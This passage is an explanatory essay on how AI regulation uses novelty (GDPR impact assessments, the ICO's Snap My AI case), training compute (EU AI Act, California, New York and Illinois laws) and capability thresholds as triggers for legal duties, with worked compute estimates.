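# Novelty, compute and capability as triggers for AI regulatory obligations

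## What makes a duty apply, and the three triggers used for AI

In regulation, a trigger is the condition that makes a duty apply. Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) rely mainly on three: novelty, compute and capability. European privacy law requires organisations to write an assessment before handling personal data in ways likely to be risky, and it singles out new technology as a sign of such risk. The EU AI Act and the laws of three US states attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In their own safety policies, AI companies promise stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.

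Legislatures seldom impose a duty on everyone, because most duties cost money and many of those who would pay pose little danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an example from American labour law. Employers must keep logs of injuries and illnesses at work, but businesses with 10 or fewer employees are largely exempt. The trigger is having an eleventh employee, and the duty is keeping the log. A regulator could change either one without changing the other. Even exempt businesses must report a death at work, because that duty has its own trigger.

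Arguments about AI laws can easily confuse a law's trigger with its duties. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely if it took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. In his veto message he objected to the trigger, writing that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the training-cost test and mostly required disclosure, but kept the 10^26 threshold, the part of the trigger most open to his objection. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the newer law as much lighter.

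### The proxy and the risk

In the labour example, headcount is a proxy, which is something easy to observe that stands in for what the rule is really about. Anyone can count employees, and the count stands in for a firm's capacity to cope with paperwork, though it is a poor guide to danger.

In AI law, the proxy usually stands in for risk, and SB 53 defines the two separately. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, including expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition of a "frontier model" is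 based on training compute and includes none of these criteria. It covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

Some proxies are very closely tied to the harm. US product law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure that hazard directly. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk that way, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a threshold (the level of the measured quantity at which the trigger is met) as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what can be measured. They add that a threshold sorts cases into only two groups, although most risks vary by degree.

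A trigger can be over-inclusive, covering systems that don't need the duty, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do. A rule that used headcount to measure danger would miss a roofing crew of nine and cover a bookbinder with a staff of twelve. Lowering the threshold to five would cover the roofers, but also many more bookbinders. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so a regulator who wants to reduce both needs a better proxy or a second test. Critics of SB 1047 feared both errors. They argued that a threshold nobody could update might capture routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). California's legislature acknowledged the second concern in SB 53, whose findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk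 and may then need further legislation.

### Lines, presumptions and filters

A compute threshold can be a fixed rule or a presumption that can be challenged. The three state laws use a fixed rule. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it proves harmless, and one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, however capable it is. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its class of models with systemic risk, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, as Third Way, another Washington think tank, explains. Bommasani and colleagues list other grounds that the Act allows, including the size of the data set and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. They also mention a scientific panel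 that can alert the regulator to models that fall outside the numerical thresholds. A presumption corrects some of the errors of a fixed rule, but it requires expert staff and argument, and it leaves developers less certain about which obligations apply to them.

The duty that follows a trigger matters as much as the trigger itself. Some triggers are filters that lead only to a closer look, while others require safeguards as soon as the condition is met. The privacy assessment is a filter because it first produces a judgement about risk. SB 53 is mostly a filter too. A large developer above the compute line must publish a safety framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and the mitigations it applies as a result. The compute trigger thus leads to a capability trigger that the developer writes itself. The EU Act combines the two designs.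 Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider must evaluate its model and assess the risks, but it must also secure the model against theft and intrusion regardless of the evaluation's result.

A filter that catches too many models does limited harm, since each model caught needlessly requires only some testing and a document. Missing models is more serious, because a model the filter misses may never face the tests that follow. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. They suggest that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy initial screen for developers who may warrant more scrutiny.

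### When each trigger can be known

An organisation can judge whether a planned use of technology is new before it has built or bought anything. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies where a type of processing, "in particular using new technologies", is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, must then carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) "prior to the processing". The legal test is high risk, which also depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, so newness alone is not sufficient. Regulators have issued criteria that make this test more concrete. A technology that is new when one project is planned may be routine by the next, even though the data at risk are the same.

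Developers estimate training compute before training starts because they have to budget for it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the laws count the total over the whole of training, not the speed of the machine. The state laws make use of these advance estimates. California's definition covers a person who has "initiated" the training of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a developer can have duties on the first day of a training run. The count can also rise later because it includes fine-tuning and other material modifications. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one, and far fewer models exceed it. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

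Capability can be known only once there is something to test. Developers can examine partly trained versions, but they can't test the finished model until it exists, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the best it can do. Governments may learn of a capability even later. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. According to CSIS, it was only after this that the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before release, and the order it issued in June was voluntary.

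These differences in timing limit what each trigger can do, because a duty can hardly bind a developer before the developer can know that it applies. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on training data, which make little sense if a developer discovers only after deployment that it is covered. A capability test on the finished model comes too late to trigger duties about how the model is trained, whereas a compute figure is available early enough. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must take into account how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does better on the first two criteria, but capability may do better on the third, because outsiders with access to a model can rerun a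 test, while checking a compute figure may require monitoring the machines that the developer used.

### The regimes side by side

Some of these rules are not yet in force as of December 2026. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers followed a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act starts on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law starts the same day, except for its framework and audit duties, which begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Company frameworks date from 2023 and began as voluntary documents. Twenty companies signed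 a common set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

| Regime | Trigger | Who applies it | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 35 (since May 2018) | Likely high risk, "in particular using new technologies" | The controller, under a data protection authority | Written impact assessment before processing |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (since August 2025) | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; designation possible below | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
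| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; upper tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer; the Attorney General enforces | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; upper tier: published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | The developer; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; upper tier also files a disclosure statement |
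| Illinois law (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California | The developer; the state emergency agency and Attorney General oversee | As in New York; upper tier also pays for a yearly outside audit |
| Company safety frameworks (since 2023) | Capability thresholds that the company sets | The company | Stronger safeguards, or a halt to development or release |

The state laws again show that similar triggers can carry different duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), notes that Illinois, the third state with such a law, is the first to require an independent audit. All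 three laws also have two tiers. A developer that passes 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents even if its revenue is modest. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also produce the full framework.

In every row, the regulated organisation is the first to decide whether the trigger is met. It holds the relevant facts, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that there could be little compliance under an earlier New York rule that let companies alone decide whether they were covered. The capability thresholds in the last row are written by companies themselves, but they can acquire legal force for companies that first pass a compute threshold. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Under the New York law, the Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million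 for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

### Four tests for a trigger

Four tests make it possible to compare triggers as different as novelty and compute. The most basic is whether a trigger keeps tracking risk as the technology spreads and becomes cheaper. A proxy that worked well when the rule was drafted can become less accurate. Novelty does so as people get used to a technology, and compute does so as better methods reach the same capability with less training.

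Another test is whether those subject to the rule can avoid the trigger without making anything safer, by changing what they build, how they count compute or how hard they look for capabilities. The next test is which systems the trigger wrongly covers (over-inclusion) and which it wrongly misses (under-inclusion). How much these errors matter depends on the duty, because requiring a needless form is much less serious than imposing a needless ban.

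The last test is who may change the trigger, and how quickly. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. New York's amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company can change its own capability thresholds at any time, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

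## The case for newness: impact assessments under privacy law

Under the Data Protection Directive of 1995, organisations in Europe generally had to notify a regulator when they processed personal data, however harmless the processing. The GDPR abolished this duty because its drafters concluded that it took time and money and did not always protect people better. Instead, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only where processing is likely to result in a high risk.

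The drafters give their reasons in recital 89, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble. Recitals are not binding, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, which are. Recital 89's examples of processing that may carry a high risk include processing that involves new technologies, processing "of a new kind" that the controller has never assessed, and older processing that needs an assessment because of the time that has passed since it began.

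Of these examples, only new technologies appear in Article 35(1) itself, as an illustration of high risk. Article 35(3) lists three cases in which a DPIA is always mandatory, none of which refers to new technology: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Recital 91 also refers to new technology, but to technology "used on a large scale".

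The resulting duty is mostly to think through the processing and record the reasoning. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and its version of the two relevant articles, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, requires the same minimum contents as the European one. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. It must review the assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes. Under Article 36, if a high risk would remain despite the controller's safeguards, the controller must also consult the regulator before it starts processing.

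### Nine criteria and a rule of thumb

"Likely to result in a high risk" gives little help to a manager deciding whether to buy a piece of software. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European privacy regulators, tried to make the phrase usable shortly before the GDPR took effect. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually cited by their number, WP248, the regulators set out nine criteria:

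1. evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. processing on a large scale
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients and employees
8. innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions
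9. processing that itself stops people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

The Working Party's rule of thumb is that processing that meets two of the nine criteria usually requires a DPIA. One criterion may sometimes be enough, and a controller whose processing meets two may still decide against an assessment if it documents its reasons and records the views of its data protection officer. When it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommends doing one. An organisation that skips a mandatory DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

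Unlike the other criteria, the eighth, innovative use, concerns how much is known about a technology. The others describe the data, the people or the effects, and the possible harm is usually easy to see, such as a hospital leaking medical records or a bank wrongly refusing a loan. The Article 29 Working Party explains that a new technology can involve novel ways of collecting and using data, and that its personal and social consequences "may be unknown". The assessment is meant to help the controller identify those consequences. The Working Party's examples of innovative use are a door-entry system that combines fingerprints with face recognition, and some applications of the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects that collect and transmit data.

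The same idea explains when a controller can skip an assessment. The Working Party describes DPIAs as a way of studying new situations, so a situation that has already been studied doesn't need another one. Several towns that install similar camera systems can share one assessment, and a railway can cover all its stations with one.

Under the two-criteria rule, newness changes the outcome only when processing meets exactly one of the other eight criteria. If it meets two or more, the controller needs a DPIA anyway, and if it meets none, newness brings the total only to one. Innovative use appears in only one of the guidelines' nine worked examples, a camera system that watches driving on highways and uses video analysis to pick out cars and read their number plates. The system also meets the systematic monitoring criterion, so without newness it would meet only one. But a controller that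 monitored public roads on a large scale would probably need a DPIA under Article 35(3) even without newness.

### The British list and the Board's correction

Article 35(4) requires each national regulator to publish a list of the processing that needs a DPIA. In 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) drafted a list under which the use of new or innovative technology was enough by itself to require one. The ICO was one of 22 authorities that sent drafts to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of regulators that had just replaced the Working Party and whose task is to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently.

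The EDPB disagreed with the ICO. In *Avizul nr. 22/2018* (2018), the Romanian text of its opinion on the British draft, it considered that innovative technology does not necessarily carry a high risk by itself, but requires a DPIA when combined with at least one other criterion. It asked the ICO to add that condition and to refer to "innovative" technology. It took the same view of biometric, genetic and location data, which the British draft had also treated as enough on their own to require a DPIA. The ICO could have declined, with reasons, but *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, the contents page of its detailed guidance, records that it revised the guidance to adopt the opinion.

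The ICO's revised list, *Examples of processing ‘likely to result in high risk’*, still includes AI. Its examples of innovative technologies include artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning, connected and autonomous vehicles, wearable devices, and market research that measures brain activity. A controller that uses any of them innovatively must do a DPIA if the processing also meets any other WP248 criterion. This rule is firmer than the Working Party's rule of thumb, which applied only "in most cases". The ICO also lists the application of AI to an existing process as an example of large-scale profiling, which requires a DPIA even if the processing meets no other criterion.

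The ICO and the Board disagreed about whether not knowing a technology's consequences is reason enough to impose a duty. A trivial case supports the Board's position. A small bookshop that uses a language model to correct typing errors in delivery addresses is using a new technology, but it is hard to see what an assessment would protect. The ICO's original position also has some merit, because a regulator that requires a second, familiar risk factor will miss a technology whose danger comes from something nobody has yet listed as a risk.

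Such a technology can still require a DPIA. The Board treats every national list as an elaboration of Article 35(1), which prevails over the list, so a controller that foresees a high risk from newness alone must still do the assessment. The ICO also tells controllers that they may decide that innovative technology calls for a DPIA without any other factor. But this leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to use the technology, whereas a DPIA would have been automatic under the ICO's first draft.

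The eighth criterion remains in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a standard form that the Board adopted for public consultation in March 2026. Controllers tick their reasons for doing an assessment, and all nine criteria appear under the heading for new processing. A separate heading covers existing high-risk processing whose risks have changed because the processing itself or its organisational or social context has changed.

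### Which kind of "new"

People use "new" in several senses when they talk about technology, and a trigger based on newness covers different cases depending on the sense.

The ICO mainly takes "innovative technology" to mean new developments "in the world at large", relying on recital 91's reference to "the achieved state of technological knowledge". A customer database installed in 2026 is not innovative technology, even if it is the firm's first.

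A technology can also be new to the organisation. The ICO rejects this sense for the innovation criterion. There is a case for it, though, because staff who have never used a tool are more likely to misuse it. Recital 89 is closer to this sense, since it gives the example of a new kind of processing that the controller has not assessed before. The organisation's history also affects whether it can use the exemption for repeated situations, because it needs an earlier assessment to reuse, either its own or a borrowed one.

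The ICO's list also covers "the novel application of existing technologies", and the Working Party's phrase "innovative use" can be read the same way. For example, cameras and number plates were both familiar before anyone connected them to software that could track a particular car.

Finally, a product can be new in the sense that it is a new version, as in California's SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Even a routine successor built by familiar methods counts. This condition is much easier to apply than the European one, because a release has a date and nobody has to judge the state of technological knowledge. It also has a different role, since a new version only determines when the next report is due, while training compute determines which models the law covers.

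### A hospital adopts an AI note-taker

Suppose a hospital buys software that records consultations, converts the speech to text and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor corrects and files in the patient's record. The supplier runs the software on its own servers, but the hospital is still the controller, so it has to do the screening.

The hospital should look first at the mandatory cases in Article 35(3). Consultations are full of health data, which the GDPR treats as a special category, and the hospital processes this data on a large scale, so it must do a DPIA. Going through the nine criteria shows how much newness contributes. The table compares the hospital with a doctor who practises alone and with a small accountancy firm that uses similar software to take minutes at staff meetings.

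| Criterion | Hospital | Doctor practising alone | Small firm's staff meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | No | No | No |
| Automated decisions | No, the doctor approves the note | No | No |
| Systematic monitoring | No, unless managers use recordings to supervise staff | No | No, on the same condition |
| Sensitive data | Yes | Yes | No, if meetings stick to business |
| Large scale | Yes | No | No |
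| Matching datasets | No | No | No |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, patients | Yes, patients | Yes, employees |
| Innovative technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks a right or service | No | No | No |
| **Count with newness** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| **Count without newness** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The result for the hospital is the same either way. The three remaining criteria are the ones the Article 29 Working Party applies to an ordinary hospital information system, which it considers likely to require a DPIA.

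Newness does change the result for the accountancy firm. Employees count as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse what their employer proposes, but that meets only one criterion. Newness is a second, and under the British list the combination makes a DPIA compulsory.

The doctor's case is less clear. Even without newness she meets two criteria, which would normally be enough to require a DPIA. But recital 91 provides that an individual physician's patient data are not large-scale and that a DPIA should not be mandatory, so the Working Party marks this case "No". If she adopts the note-taker, the ICO's list requires a DPIA, because it covers innovative technology combined with any other criterion, regardless of scale. She could argue that the recital still exempts her. A regulator could answer that the drafters had in mind a doctor keeping records, not one sending recordings to a software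 company.

Newness still matters to the hospital after the screening. The hospital probably has a DPIA for its patient records, but the Working Party allows reuse only where the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing are very similar. The note-taker creates new recordings and sends them to an outside company, and it can add words to the record that the patient never said. The Working Party also gives the arrival of a new technology as an example of a change in risk that may call for a DPIA. The supplier can help by providing an assessment of its product, but the hospital remains responsible for assessing how its clinics will use it.

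### Snap's My AI

The ICO's investigation of Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, shows how a regulator uses newness in practice. The investigation concerned My AI, a chatbot inside the app that runs on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap began considering such a feature in January 2023, launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap's first DPIA was dated 24 February, three days before the processing began, so the dispute was about whether the assessment was good enough.

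On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which threatened to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had done a proper assessment. In its announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO stressed that assessing the risk was particularly important because the product combined innovative technology with the data of children aged 13 to 17. Teenagers made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April 2023.

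By then Snap had written four versions of its DPIA, and the ICO provisionally found all of them inadequate. Several of the gaps concerned novelty. Snap had not considered how talking to a generative chatbot differed from typing into a search box, or whether people would therefore give the chatbot different or more sensitive information. It also had not assessed the risk that users, especially teenagers, would not understand what happened to their data because the technology was new and complex. In its risk tables, Snap rated the likelihood and severity of harm in single words, without explanation. In the first two versions, it said that teenagers faced "compounded" risks but proposed no measures specifically for them.

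All four versions also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted". If that rating was correct, Article 36 required Snap to consult the regulator before launch. Snap answered that its staff had judged the risk to be medium but had written the wrong word, and that nobody noticed the mistake as it carried over from one version to the next. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The Commissioner remarked that such an important error had survived four versions of a supposedly rigorous process, but accepted the explanation.

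Snap submitted a fifth version of its assessment on 22 November 2023. In it, Snap acknowledged the "relative novelty" of the technology and compared chatbots with older services that answer queries. Snap judged that the risk of teenagers misunderstanding how their data was used was high without safeguards and low with them. The safeguards for teenagers included passing each user's age range to OpenAI so that answers would be suitable for their age, a notice telling them to speak to an adult if they were unsure about the chatbot's information, and a way for parents to see whether their child was using My AI.

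The case ended on 21 May 2024 without a fine or an enforcement notice. The Commissioner found that Snap had a compliant DPIA as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after My AI launched, and made no final ruling that the earlier versions had broken the law. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) quotes Stephen Almond, who signed the decision, calling the investigation "a warning shot for industry".

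Snap would have needed a DPIA even without the newness criterion, because My AI handled sensitive data from very many people, including children. Newness had more effect on what the assessment had to contain. It gave the regulator grounds to ask what was different about this product, a question that earlier versions of the assessment had neglected. But the regulator had limited power to judge the answer. Snap concluded that people would, "if anything", be more tentative with a chatbot than with a search engine, and the Commissioner expressly took no position on whether that was reasonable. It was enough that Snap had considered the point. He cited a High Court judgment about police use of personal data, under which a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration" and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking.

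### The argument for a trigger without a metric

The strongest argument for newness builds on the Working Party's remark about unknown consequences. A compute threshold is useful only if someone has found a quantity that rises with danger, and a capability test only if someone has thought of the danger and designed a test for it. A newness trigger requires neither, so the ICO could require Snap to consider how much more a fourteen-year-old confides in a chatbot than in a search box, even though a legislature would have struggled to quantify the difference. On this view, the lack of a metric is an advantage, because the risks that most need examining early are often ones nobody has learned to measure.

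A trigger based on newness also applies to organisations that use the technology. A single language model may draft advertisements in an office and psychiatric notes in a hospital, and its developer may know little about either use. The hospital knows who its patients are, what they say in consultations and who can open their files. Laws based on training compute put duties on developers, so they don't cover a hospital that only uses the model. The Article 29 Working Party describes the DPIA as scalable, so that even a small controller can design one to suit its processing.

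The duty applies before anyone has been harmed. The Working Party wants controllers to start the assessment as early in the design as possible, even if some details of the processing are still unknown, because the assessment is meant to help them decide. At that stage, a hospital can still choose another supplier or turn off the storage of recordings. The GDPR also applied to generative AI without being amended. The EU adopted it in 2016, and its reference to new technologies covered My AI seven years later.

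Because a needless assessment costs only a document, European regulators can also afford to recommend one in doubtful cases.

Critics can reply that a condition with no metric is only as reliable as the person applying it. The controller decides whether its own technology is innovative, and has an interest in deciding that it is not. The ICO reduced this problem by naming technologies, so a company using AI can hardly claim to be unsure, though a technology can stay on a list after it has stopped being new. Naming technologies does not ensure that the assessments are good, however. The trigger can make an organisation ask what is unfamiliar about its project, but the organisation may answer in single words, as Snap's first four attempts showed.

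A further objection is that newness seldom determines whether an assessment is required. Large or sensitive projects usually meet two other criteria already, and newness alone has not been enough on the British list since 2018. Supporters of the criterion can point to the accountancy firm. Many organisations adopt AI in small ways that raise only one familiar concern, and newness is the second criterion that makes an assessment necessary. The criterion therefore has the most effect on small deployers and the least on hospitals and large platforms, which would have to do an assessment anyway.

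## The case for training compute

Supporters of compute thresholds want a trigger that leaves less room for judgement than novelty does. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, as it processes data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

### Estimating the total

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters every time) performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

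training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25.

In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual share at 20% to 60%. At 40%, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 26 days.

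Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so they recommended that developers report both estimates. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

### Which operations count

The run described so far is pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They may also train it on synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models.

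Suppose that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the example take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer also has a model of the same size write 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and keeps the best tenth for training. Writing text takes only two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Together these stages add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

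A model's compute total depends on whether the law counts the later stages of training. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used before deployment to enhance a model's capabilities, such as in pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission therefore tells providers that they should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
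|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer builds into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
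| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |

Other experts would count less compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which puts the example model at 9 × 10^24, under the threshold. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that repeating the count for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Erben and colleagues would count fine-tuning but exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests including it. Their count would be 9.8 × 10^24, which is also under the threshold.

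The argument that later stages of training use too little compute to matter has weakened since 2024. By 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was using about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, admitted they would not have predicted this change a year earlier. The Commission's broader count accounts for the change better but requires more record-keeping.

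### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 presumption thus treats compute as evidence of capability, and the provider may try to show that this evidence is misleading.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the developer in the example had already planned its synthetic data and post-training, it would have to notify the Commission then. If it added them later, the two weeks would start when it knew the total would pass 10^25. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it.

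A provider seeking an exemption must submit its arguments with the notice. It bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far it exceeds the threshold, so the example model, only 10% over, would have a better case than one trained with ten times as much compute. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, so a provider cannot win one for a highly capable model by showing that it refuses dangerous requests. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides, and the Commission can withdraw an exemption if the facts change.

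The Act also places lighter duties on general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It defines these models by their generality and gives no compute figure, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is about the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters. The Commission gives eight unnamed examples, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It changed the figure after a public consultation. It had decided that some smaller models in its original sample were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had built them for research.

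The lower figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, because it can do only one kind of task.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

A company that adapts a model trained by another company can become a provider itself. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A bank that uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune the model on its own documents is far below this threshold. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

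The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction, one-third, because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed compute threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as high enough to leave out most fine-tuning.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The lower figure is oddly strict for models just under the systemic-risk threshold. If the example developer had stopped after pre-training and kept its figures secret, a customer unable to estimate them would become a provider after using about a ninetieth of the compute that the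 ordinary rule allows.

### The American definitions

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. Under the order, developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the resulting models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The general threshold was meant for future models, and according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024.

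Three states have since adopted the figure. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA. Including integer operations matters because developers could otherwise avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to refer simply to "operations" for the same reason. California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Illinois counts the same stages, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

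The original version of New York's law also required compute costs above $100 million. Legislators dropped that test when they aligned the law with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The example model, at 1.1 × 10^25, has about a ninth of the compute needed to come under the state laws. For a model closer to 10^26, the developer would have to decide whether generating synthetic data is part of training, because California's definition does not mention it.

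California's definition also has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Under the vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used more than a fixed amount of compute, 3 × 10^25 operations. An Illinois Senate amendment provided that the original developer would not be responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated person, and that this person would count as a frontier developer only if the version met the definition.

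### Heim and Koessler's argument

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve attention, because it combines several useful features that other measures lack.

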